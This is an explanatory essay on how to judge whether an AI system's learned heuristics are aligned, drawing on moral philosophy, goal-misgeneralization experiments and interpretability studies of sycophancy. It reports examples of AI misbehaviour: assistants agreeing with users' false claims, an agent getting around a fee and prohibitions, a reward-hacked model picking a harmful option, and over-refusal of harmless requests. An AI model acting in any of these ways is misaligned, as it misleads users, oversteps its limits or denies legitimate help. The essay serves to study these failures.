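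Unclear instructions don't fully excuse the habit, even where they explain the result. People want an agent to respect many limits that they never state, and Park reports Anthropic's observation that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. A habit that oversteps whenever a request is vague will therefore go wrong often. Whether we blame the instructions or the habit matters more for choosing a remedy. Stating the scope takes little effort and worked very well in these tests, so developers should do it in any case. But whoever states the scope has to think of every limit that belongs in it, and the people who sent Claude to random web pages, for example, hadn't thought of a murder inquiry.

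## What besides its triggers could make a heuristic misaligned?

Better triggers would have prevented most of the harm when models agreed with users who were wrong and when agents continued despite prohibitions. But an urge to deceive people seems bad whatever triggers it, so whether a heuristic is aligned may not depend entirely on its triggers.

### Pushes that are nearly always bad

In the formula for judging a heuristic, v(c) is the value of its push in each kind of situation. For an urge to deceive, v(c) is negative almost everywhere, so nearly any triggers would give a negative total. The urge therefore counts as misaligned, as most people would expect, but its push explains this much better than its triggers do.

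An urge to deceive has a much worse range of possible scores than an urge to agree. In the invented example of 1,000 conversations, agreeing was worth 700 points in total where the user was right and −1,250 where the user was wrong, so an urge to agree could score anything from −1,250 to +700, depending on its triggers. Suppose that deceiving the user would be worth +1 in two conversations, perhaps because the user is hunting for a former partner who is in hiding, and −10 in the other 998. An urge to deceive could then score anything from −9,980 to +2.

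So the push sets the range of possible scores, and the triggers determine where in that range the heuristic falls. The push also determines how precise the triggers have to be. An urge to agree that always fires when the user is right can also fire in up to 56% of conversations with a mistake, small or grave, before its total turns negative. An urge to deceive that fires in both of the helpful conversations can fire in only about one in 5,000 of the others. Training is unlikely to produce a cue that precise, so a developer can reject an urge to deceive without studying its triggers.

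Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, makes a similar distinction about people's reasons. She calls a reason "sinister" if it conflicts with morality in its essence. If Jeanne is rude to Joseph because she enjoys hurting people, her reason is sinister. It isn't sinister if she only wants to vent the tension of a long day, because that desire, like love or the desire for money, sometimes leads to bad actions and sometimes to good or harmless ones. The same is true of an urge to please or a habit of finishing tasks.

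Arpaly adds that a person with sinister motives isn't always worse than one without them. Being indifferent enough to kill for profit is much worse than enjoying unnerving one's subordinates. The same is true of heuristics. If an urge to make petty digs at users lost 0.1 points in each of 1,000 conversations, it would score −100. The indiscriminate urge to agree scored −550, even though agreeing often helps and petty digs never do.

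Deceiving also seems bad everywhere partly because the word excludes harmless false statements. An assistant that plays a villain in a user's story says false things without deceiving anyone. If we called the push "saying something false", we would need triggers to distinguish fiction from lies. Similarly, "injuring" sounds worse than "cutting" because it excludes a surgeon's cuts.

### Courage and arsenic

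People often talk as if an influence could be good or bad in itself, whatever it does on a particular occasion. The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested in 1978 how this could make sense. In a passage reproduced in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), she compares the word "courage" with the word "poison". Arsenic is a poison even though it doesn't always act as one. Likewise, courage is a virtue even though it doesn't act as one when a murderer uses it for bad ends.

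According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot also noticed that people may say a murder "took courage" but resist calling it an "act of courage". In 1989 she accepted calling an action an "act of courage" when its evil goal is distant from the action itself, as when someone fighting in an unjust war saves his companions.

On this view, a heuristic could be aligned or misaligned overall, even if it acts differently in particular cases. The narrower urge to agree leads to endorsing a grave mistake in one of every 1,000 conversations, and we could call it an aligned heuristic that fails to act like one in that conversation. This description is sensible and fits the formula, because a misfire lowers the total without necessarily making it negative.

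But Foot's comparison doesn't show that a heuristic's push alone determines whether it is aligned. Arsenic counts as a poison because of what it usually does to living things, and Foot describes virtues as powers to produce good action and good desires. So a thing's standing character already summarizes what it does in many cases. A commenter on the 2009 post objected that courage is still a virtue in a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause, even though most of us would prefer Nazis to be spineless. Someone pointed out in reply that anyone who thinks so must explain what makes courage a virtue, if not its tendency to produce good action. The objection may be right about what we admire, but we can admire a quality in someone and still wish they lacked it. For an AI system, whether we want it to have a quality matters more than whether we admire that quality.

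We also need to know which cases are usual. Foot's answer for people was that virtues correct common human tendencies, such as excessive fear, so that "everything is seen to depend on what human nature is like". An AI system has no comparable nature. The narrower urge to agree did well in a general service and badly among people asking about medicines, and nothing about agreeing makes either service the right one to judge it by.

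Foot's remarks are still useful for choosing words. Claude showed persistence when it got a state agency's data without paying the fee, but few people would call that diligence, because the word suggests a proper purpose. Developers who say they want a diligent agent have therefore already partly indicated when it should stop.

### Doing right by accident

Barbara Herman, a philosopher who defends Kant's ethics, imagined a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. The person feels sorry for the stranger, who is in fact a thief, and helps. Weber (2003), in *The Motive of Duty and the Nature of Emotions*, assumes that the right thing to do is to call the police, unless the thief is at risk of death or serious injury.

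So far the problem is with the trigger, because the sight of someone struggling usually goes with a good reason to help, but here it doesn't. One remedy is to narrow the trigger. Weber considers the suggestion that "proper" sympathy wouldn't arise for a thief at all, just as proper love for a child would take account of her need to learn to fend for herself. Another remedy is to leave the sympathy alone and check the action it motivates. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, describes this check as a filter. Beth can help her friend John move house purely out of friendship, but she would refuse if a disaster relief effort needed her medical skills. For an assistant, these remedies correspond to retraining the urge to agree and adding a fact-checking step.

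Herman also worried about cases where sympathy leads to the right action. As Isserow explains it, someone may act rightly from both sympathy and duty when the two happen to align, but the same motives could fail when sympathy favours the wrong action. Someone who helps an honest stranger would then be acting rightly partly by luck. If this counts against the sympathetic person, a heuristic could be misaligned even when it does good.

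Arpaly's version of this worry is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the motive being unreliable. Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly imagines a world where some invisible hand makes the grocer's profit motive reliably produce right actions. She thinks his fairness would still seem accidental, because he isn't responding to anything that makes fair prices right. Similarly, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a superior book only by accident.

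### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent something like this grocer. It was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

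They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent stayed skilful but appeared to pursue the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by how a system behaves, whether or not the system represents a goal internally. A learned heuristic like "in these levels, move right" would be enough.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of such an agent's success is accidental. With the coin in random places, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random between running right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the extra 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends rather than from an interest in coins. They also found the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in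 view behind it.

Training can leave such an agent in place because the average reward hardly changes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from its stand-in. An agent that follows the stand-in perfectly then earns an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best possible average, and α is no greater than ε, it may accept this one. For example, if the coin were out of place in one level in 10,000 and ε were 0.001, training could accept an agent that never learned to look for coins. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

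### Does the reason add anything?

The CoinRun agent and a real coin-seeker could behave alike in every training level and differ only in levels where the coin is somewhere else. Saying that the agent succeeded for the wrong reason seems to mean, at least in part, that it would fail in situations that may not have come up yet. That is a complaint about triggers, as long as we count possible situations as well as actual ones. The same goes for an assistant that trusts anyone who sounds like an expert, and for the grocer, who would presumably overcharge if competition no longer kept prices down.

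Arpaly herself uses an imagined situation to tell good reasons from bad ones. Steve is a teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. He deserves praise for this if he is devoted to his students, but not if he has a blind work ethic that would also have kept him managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. She would reply that Steve's motive is what matters, and that what he would do in the factory is only evidence of it. She may be right when the question is whether to praise Steve.

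An experiment with language models shows how hard it can be to find the reason without varying the situation. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then shuffled the options. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, compared with 67% for a version trained on shuffled options. In about 29% of the problems, its written reasoning reached the right number but it chose a wrong option. Anyone who read its reasoning on problems where A was correct would have thought it chose A because of the mathematics.

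The researchers also offered this model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The test used only one prompt, and larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't take the shortcut in mathematics. Still, the result shows that even an innocent tendency like "choose A" can lead to harmful choices without any preference for harm.

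Firing for the wrong reason probably doesn't make a heuristic misaligned if the reason makes no difference in any possible situation. Suppose a program has to pick out triangles with three equal sides, and one heuristic fires when the sides are equal while another fires when the angles are equal. In ordinary geometry these are always the same triangles, so it would be odd to call one heuristic aligned and the other misaligned, even if the customer cares only about sides. If the program measures angles less accurately than sides, the heuristics will disagree about some drawings, but that is a difference in their triggers.

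Whether a heuristic is aligned is a separate question from whether it deserves praise. In another of Arpaly's examples, two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. They don't deserve equal praise, even though their gifts may be equally desirable. Calling a heuristic aligned is more like judging the gift than the giver, and by Arpaly's standard a heuristic may never deserve praise. She says we wouldn't praise Huckleberry Finn if he had helped Jim escape slavery through a mechanism like the human fondness for big-eyed animals, because he wouldn't have been acting for reasons.

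Reasons are still useful for deciding which possible situations to examine. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert partner showed the way. At test time they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner, although its inputs included the points it was losing. It would have scored better by doing nothing. Someone who knew the agent was responding to its partner would have thought to test it with a bad one.

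### What training selected it for

We can also judge a heuristic by what it is for. A diseased heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is its function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains functions by history. Roughly, a heart's function is what earlier hearts did that helps explain why this one exists. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends a similar view for biological traits, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it.

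Reinforcement also selects, because it strengthens whatever led to reward, so perhaps a heuristic's function is to do whatever earned the reward. Millikan meant her account to cover learned behaviours. Some philosophers object that theories of this type can't give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime, but Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that they misunderstand Millikan.

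If heuristics have functions, we can distinguish a broken heuristic from one that works as before but in the wrong place. Suppose a faulty update scrambles the selective assistant's cue for true statements, so that the assistant starts agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its heuristic is then malfunctioning. If developers move the narrower urge to the medicines service, it still works as it always did, but outside the conditions in which it earned its rewards. The developers should repair the first heuristic, but they could simply move the second one back.

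Millikan argues that we can't define normal conditions as average conditions, or in any other way that doesn't refer to history. If someone threw every mouse except Amos into outer space, the average mouse would be in space, and Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Whether history can explain malfunction is also disputed. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that historical accounts make malfunction impossible. Sullivan-Bissett (2016) responds to him in *Malfunction defended* and concedes that these accounts need some adjustment.

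The main problem with using functions to judge alignment is that a heuristic can perform its function perfectly and still be misaligned. If graders rewarded flattery, then the function of the urge to please is to produce flattery. The urge would be working perfectly if it made an assistant flatter everyone, and defective if it didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. On a historical account of function, whatever the feedback strengthened in those systems had the function of convincing people.

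Appealing to the developers' intentions would not by itself save the historical approach, because the urge to please would then have two functions. Millikan allows a thing to derive its function from the function of whatever produced it, which helps explain how a newly invented can opener can be a can opener even if it doesn't work. Developers set up training to produce accurate assistants, so the urge to please may have the function of making answers accurate, which would make flattery a defect after all. But the urge would also have a function that comes from what the graders rewarded. To prefer the developers' version, we would have to say that their wishes matter more, which would mean judging the heuristic by what people want, as v(c) already does.

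Millikan didn't claim that having a function makes something good. She quotes what Christopher Robin says about his train brake, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet", and remarks that the joke is in calling it very good, not in calling it a brake.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee an aligned heuristic either. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that a system learns from the situations in training as well as the scoring rule, and that success in those situations may not carry over to the ones people care about. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the coin even though every reward had been correct. Moving right had earned a reward only because it led to the coin, so on Millikan's account the function of moving right is arguably to get the coin, which is what the designers wanted.

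One more case makes history look irrelevant to alignment. Millikan imagines that a cosmic accident produces an exact double of a person, and she accepts that the double's heart has no function because it has no history. Suppose a random process produced a network identical to the selective assistant. On her account, its heuristics would have no functions, but it would give users the same answers as the original, so a developer would have no reason to prefer the trained one.

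A heuristic's training history is still good evidence of what it will do in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Agents continued to favour features of their first object, even when the second object lacked those features. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the agent preferred. Brown and Young could predict these choices fairly accurately from the training history. But two identical agents would make the same choices even if their histories differed, so history is only evidence about a heuristic's triggers.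 Once we know the triggers, it doesn't help us judge whether the heuristic is aligned.

### How much of "entirely" is left?

Besides its triggers, a heuristic's alignment depends on the behaviour it pushes towards, how hard it pushes, the system it is in, that system's users, and the standard used to judge it. If two heuristics match in all these other respects but only one is aligned, they must fire in different situations, whatever their reasons or histories. These situations have to include ones that the system could plausibly meet but hasn't met yet. Otherwise, the CoinRun agent would count as aligned because of its training levels.

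Without those conditions, the claim is false. An urge to agree and an urge to deceive could both fire exactly when the user is right, and only the urge to agree would be aligned. Triggers determine whether an urge is aligned only when the urge helps in some situations and does harm in others, which may technically be true even of an urge to deceive. But agreeing with people and finishing tasks help so often that realistic triggers can make an urge to do either one aligned, which is probably why the stronger claim looked plausible.

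## Where does one heuristic end and another begin?

To judge a heuristic, we have to know which heuristic we are judging. "It agrees with users" could describe one tendency with mixed results, or it could describe both a good tendency to agree with true claims and a bad one to yield to pressure. Two developers could agree on everything an assistant does but count its heuristics differently, and so reach different verdicts. The same question arises for Turner's example of a liking for candy, which consists of thousands of small rules that he calls subshards.

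The invented examples of 1,000 conversations and 1,000 obstacles show how much depends on the count.

| | Total if we count one heuristic | Totals if we count two |
|---|---|---|
| Urge to agree | −550 | +700 (user is right), −1,250 (user is wrong) |
| Habit of carrying on | +210 | +970 (after errors), −760 (after prohibitions) |

Dividing a heuristic in two doesn't change its total effect, because the two parts cover the same situations as the original. But after the division, the misaligned urge to agree includes an aligned heuristic, and a habit that looked aligned on average includes a misaligned one. Someone who kept dividing could split any mixed heuristic into one that only helps and one that only does harm, which would make every verdict trivial.

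A limit on how often a heuristic fires in grave situations is even easier to evade. Suppose the limit is 5%, and an urge to agree fires in 4 of the 50 conversations with a grave mistake (8%). If we count it as two urges that fire in two conversations each, both fire in 4% and pass.

### The maple tree outside the window

Philosophers call a very similar difficulty the generality problem. It arises for reliabilists, who judge whether a belief is justified by how reliable the process behind it is. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of her window one sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The sequence of events in her brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's process belongs to endlessly many types, including seeing, judging a tree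 by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, the window). The last type is usually unreliable, so whether Smith's belief comes out as justified depends on which type we pick.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of choosing types case by case, it must give plausible verdicts, and it must not build the verdict into the description of the type. For example, a reliabilist could recognise just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". The verdicts might be plausible, but they would depend entirely on the quality of the evidence, which is already part of each type's description. Dividing the urge to agree into "agreeing when it helps" and "agreeing when it does harm" fails for the same reason. For a division to be useful, somebody must be able to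 draw it before knowing which cases turned out well.

Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak", but some of their objections matter much less for heuristics. They reject habits as the relevant types partly because one habit can produce both justified and unjustified beliefs. Jones might judge the theme of every philosophy article from its last paragraph, which works only when the author states the theme there. This is a problem for reliabilists, who need the right verdict on each belief. A verdict on a heuristic covers all the situations that trigger it, so a heuristic can produce mixed results and still count as a single heuristic.

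Another of their objections does apply to assistants. Smith may have used several habits at once, such as concentrating as she looked, recalling which trees grow nearby, and counting the points on the leaves. An assistant may likewise agree because of several influences at once, in which case we can't simply attribute the agreement to one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys the main replies. One is to use the types that ordinary people use. In research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, people naming objects overwhelmingly preferred words of medium generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Jönsson found that people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions also tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters reached them. This may help explain how people judge each other's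 beliefs, but it helps much less with a neural network, because observers could all call its behaviour "agreeing" even if several unrelated mechanisms produced it.

Another reply, from Michael Bishop, is that any adequate theory of justification faces this problem, although *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) disputes his argument. Even if Bishop is right, a developer with two candidate counts of heuristics still has to choose one. Alvin Goldman gives a more useful version of the reply, in which Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots and her friend Henry can tell that she has a fairly reliable technique without being able to describe it. A developer can similarly tell that an assistant agrees with too many false claims without knowing how many heuristics are responsible. But if Geraldine used one technique from the left and another from the right, a coach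 couldn't tell from her overall rate which one to work on.

Lyons's reply in *Algorithm and Parameters* carries over best to learned heuristics. Lyons would count processes by the step-by-step procedure the mind follows. Multiplying by looking up the answer in a table is a different process from multiplying by repeated addition, even if the two always give the same answer. Psychologists widely agree that people have two routes to reading a word aloud, one that looks up the whole word and one that converts letters to sounds. But nobody thinks that recognising a ukulele takes a different visual process from recognising a candle, so the number of processes doesn't grow without limit.

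Lyons then divides processes further by general conditions that affect them, such as lighting or drunkenness. He treats the choice of environment as a separate question. This fits the earlier example, where the urge to agree remained the same heuristic when developers moved it to a service for questions about medicines.

### Counting by machinery

Researchers can look for such procedures inside a language model. Two 2026 studies did this for sycophancy by examining attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

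In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and medicine. In one example, the right answer was helium, but the user said they believed it was hydrogen. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it. They then copied the output of individual heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see whether this restored the right answer.

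In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of four attention heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where replacing ten heads cut the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Ablating (switching off) a single head in Llama restored the right answer in up to 44% of cases, and made at most 6% of answers wrong when the user gave no opinion. The heads that carry the user's opinion therefore seem largely separate from the parts of the model that recall facts.

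Mostly the same heads mattered when the answer format or the way the user expressed the opinion changed. When Llama had to write its own answer instead of picking a letter, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same. The overlap was also eight of ten when the user contradicted an answer the model had already given, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element".

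When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27. Some of the heads that mattered only under pushback seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This resembles the two routes to reading aloud, because the model abandons a correct answer in both settings but relies on partly different heads.

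Still, four shared heads out of ten is a substantial overlap. Chen and colleagues compared the 544 heads in Llama's first 17 layers, so two unrelated sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. Yielding to an opinion and yielding to bare doubt seem to be two partly overlapping mechanisms. Mistral showed a similar pattern, but Gemma yielded to bare doubt so rarely that there were only 12 usable examples, too few to test.

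Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They tested Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play someone who seeks harmony, someone who flatters to win approval, or someone who is afraid of conflict. An AI judge that saw only the replies picked the right persona out of five options 57.8% of the time. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished the three sycophantic personas perfectly.

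This separation is weaker evidence for three heuristics than it sounds, because the three personas had different instructions, and one would expect different texts to leave different traces. The classifier was still 96.7% accurate when the researchers removed the personas and relied on the situations to induce each kind of sycophancy, but those situations also differed. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting regularities in the wording.

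Their ablations suggest that the three kinds mostly share the same mechanisms. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered distinctly more for harmony-seeking than for the other two, but none was specific to flattery or fear of conflict. Switching off the ten most important heads together had only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output. The paper's abstract describes the kinds as relying on "distinct attention circuitry", which is hard to reconcile with its finding that they use "a largely shared set" of heads.

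Another of their results makes it harder to count heuristics by the machinery that produces them. Adding a few patterns of activity to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the shift towards flattery. But removing such patterns from a run that was already sycophantic never had more than about 7% of the effect of removing the layer's output. A part of the network can therefore be enough to produce an influence without being necessary for it, so a researcher who looks for sufficient parts may reach a different count from one who looks for necessary parts.

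Both studies found that a single score for sycophancy hides differences inside the model, and that the variants have something in common. They seem to conflict about how much a few heads matter, since four heads account for most of the effect in one study and ten account for very little in the other. But Chen and colleagues measured whether one answer beat another, while Jain and colleagues measured disruption to the model's predictions relative to deleting an entire layer, which damages far more than sycophancy. The studies also divided sycophancy differently, one by what the user said and the other by the persona's supposed motive, and what the user said made a much larger difference to which heads mattered. Both findings could be true, but no model has had both tests, because Jain and colleagues used only Gemma, where Chen and colleagues couldn't test pushback.

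An older experiment, in which Turner took part, found a tidier division in a much simpler network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Being visibly close to the cheese made the network more likely to go there, even after accounting for path length.

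About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activity laid over the maze) tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the decisive junction changed in 40% of cases. It changed in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 activations could often redirect the network to a new spot. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

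The 11 channels may only represent where the cheese is. Several different influences could use that information, so calling the channels the network's cheese heuristic could be a mistake. A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network that had to collect three coloured keys and then a gem. The network used the same channels for all four targets, and the level of activity indicated which one came next. Given a free choice, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. This behaviour suggests that the network has several influences, but we would count only one if we counted by channels.

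### Counting by training

Shard theory suggests counting heuristics by their reinforcement history instead, since Pope and Turner describe the computations in a shard as "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". On this view, an assistant might have two heuristics that both lead it to say "you're right" if graders rewarded it for agreeing in one set of conversations and for comforting people in another.

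The difficulty is that "similar" is vague. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Drori proposed a way to make it exact. Each reward in training leads to a small change in the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Drori suggests collecting these changes and using them to train a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to describe each change as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern would be a shard, and two training events would be similar if their changes contained the same pattern.

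Drori expects three obstacles. Storing enough changes would take a lot of memory, the autoencoder might be too large to train, and the changes might not reduce to a few patterns. There is some reason for optimism about the third, because earlier research found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model. Drori suggests that "maybe someone should try", but apparently nobody has published an attempt yet.

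Even if such an attempt succeeded, researchers would still have to choose how finely to divide the shards. A larger autoencoder can usually learn more patterns, so a small one might find a single shard for agreeing where a larger one finds separate shards for agreeing about medicine and agreeing about films. How general a shard seems would then depend on the size of the autoencoder.

Chen and colleagues compared Llama before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and found that seven of the ten most influential opinion heads were already in the top ten before that training. The training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on their scale, but left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged. If one kind of training built the influence and another strengthened it, we can't tell from the training history whether to count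 one heuristic or two.

### Counting by cue

The remaining option is to count one heuristic for each combination of a cue and a push. Yielding to "I think it's hydrogen" and yielding to "are you sure?" would be two heuristics, because the assistant responds to a different cue in each case. This usefully divides heuristics by what sets them off, which is what the verdict depends on. It also lets us describe a heuristic without saying whether its results are good.

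But a cue can be described at many levels too. The user might be stating an opinion, stating an opinion about chemistry, or saying "hydrogen" on a Tuesday. *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism* (2005) describes two dangers for reliabilists. They can define types of belief-forming process so narrowly that each occurs only once, or so broadly that a single type produces beliefs that differ in how justified they are. Heuristics can tolerate some mixing, but narrowness is just as serious a problem for them. For example, an urge to agree with one particular user about Canberra would be perfectly aligned, but we would learn nothing about the assistant from it.

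According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Beebe replied to Conee and Feldman by proposing to use the broadest class of cases that can't be divided further in any way that makes a statistical difference. For a heuristic, that would be a difference in how often it fires. If an assistant agrees with users as readily about chemistry as about physics, the subject isn't part of the cue, but if it agrees much more readily with people who say they are doctors, their claimed expertise probably is. Chen and colleagues did a similar test by varying how users expressed an opinion. The same heads responded whether users gave a letter, a name or a description, so the cue seems to be the user's preferred answer rather than any particular wording.

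Dutant and Olsson object that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out one type or makes a process reliable exactly when the belief it produces is true. For heuristics, we can avoid the second problem by dividing cases by whether the heuristic fires and ignoring whether firing helped. The first is harder to avoid. With enough data, we would find that almost any detail makes some difference to how often an assistant agrees. It might agree with 98% of claims about chemistry and 97% of claims about physics, and under a strict rule these would be two heuristics. The rule doesn't specify how large a difference has to be to count, so someone has to decide.

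### Which count should a verdict use?

None of these methods gives a single correct count for every purpose, but a verdict on whether a heuristic is aligned may not need one. Conee and Feldman describe a case in which context settles which type matters. Jones lists three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill and putting it in gear, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. He then jump-starts it and says that the process he just used is reliable, and everyone knows he means jump-starting. Conee and Feldman reject context as a general solution because someone who says Smith knows there is a maple tree outside usually has no such list in mind.

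Developers are often in Jones's position, because they can make only a limited list of changes to an assistant. It is then reasonable to count whatever they would have to keep or remove together as one heuristic. If they can't separate agreeing with true claims from agreeing with false ones, the indiscriminate urge to agree is one heuristic with a total of −550, and the assistant would be better without it. If they can separate them, they should keep the part worth +700 and remove the rest. The same reasoning applies to the habit of carrying on, which is worth +210 as a whole and +970 if developers can remove its response to prohibitions.

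On present evidence, the models that Chen and colleagues studied probably don't use separate heuristics for true and false claims. Their opinion heads mainly encoded which answer the user preferred, and carried little information about which answer was right. These heads would presumably respond similarly to a user who was right, although the experiments used only wrong opinions. The evidence better supports a division between deferring to a stated opinion and backing down when the user merely expresses doubt. These should be judged separately, because an opinion can contain information that the model lacks, while "are you sure?" contains very little.

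This makes the number of heuristics depend on the developer's tools, since a new technique could turn one heuristic into two without changing anything in the network. Counting whatever someone could separate in principle would again make the count too fine to be useful, because with enough effort a developer could probably change an assistant's answer to a single question about Canberra. But what the assistant does in each situation doesn't depend on the tools, and neither does the overall total. The tools affect only which packages of behaviour a developer has to accept or reject as a whole.

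For some heuristics, it hardly matters whether we count one or several. Any ordinary way of dividing an urge to deceive produces smaller urges to deceive, nearly all of them harmful. The count matters more for mixed heuristics, so anyone who judges one should say how they counted and check whether another reasonable count would reverse the verdict. They should also apply the limit on grave cases to the combined effect of everything in the system that pushes the same way, because if an assistant endorses 8% of its users' dangerous mistakes, it makes no difference to those users whether one urge or two caused it.

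## How can a heuristic's triggers be found and changed?

If a judgment about whether a heuristic is aligned depends on its triggers, the judgment can be no more reliable than our knowledge of those triggers. Developers don't choose a learned heuristic's triggers, so someone has to find them after training. The most direct method is to take a situation in which the heuristic fires, change only one feature, and see whether it still fires.

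### Changing one word

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, but harmless requests that sound dangerous can also trigger the resulting habit, which researchers call over-refusal. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. They then changed as few words as possible to produce 200 unsafe questions. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) to one about killing a person.

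A test needs both safe and unsafe questions. One model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, had the opposite problem, fully refusing 38% of the safe questions and partly refusing another 22%.

Llama 2 often refused to answer questions even when it had identified them as safe. When someone asked how to kill a person in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't explain this "whether in a video game or in real life". The model had the relevant information, but that information didn't affect its habit of refusing. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation, cut full refusals to 14%, so the prompt had been triggering the habit in more cases.

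The pairs in XSTest change the meaning of a question along with its wording. To isolate the wording, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Across eight open models, this lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points. Any edit might tip a borderline decision, but replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, which could easily be chance.

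In the least affected model, a single word accounted for only 3 points, so most of its refusals probably had other causes. Some requests may also contain two alarming words, each enough to trigger a refusal, so replacing only one would change nothing. Testing combinations avoids this problem but soon becomes impractical. Testing ten features one at a time takes only ten changes, but if each can be present or absent, they form 1,024 combinations.

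### Fewer misfires or a better cue?

Some recent models almost never refuse harmless requests. In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results for harmless and harmful requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. It tested each model with and without the system prompt it uses on Claude.ai, its consumer site.

| Model | Refused a harmless request, no system prompt | The same, on Claude.ai | Helped with a harmful request, no system prompt | The same, on Claude.ai |
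|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

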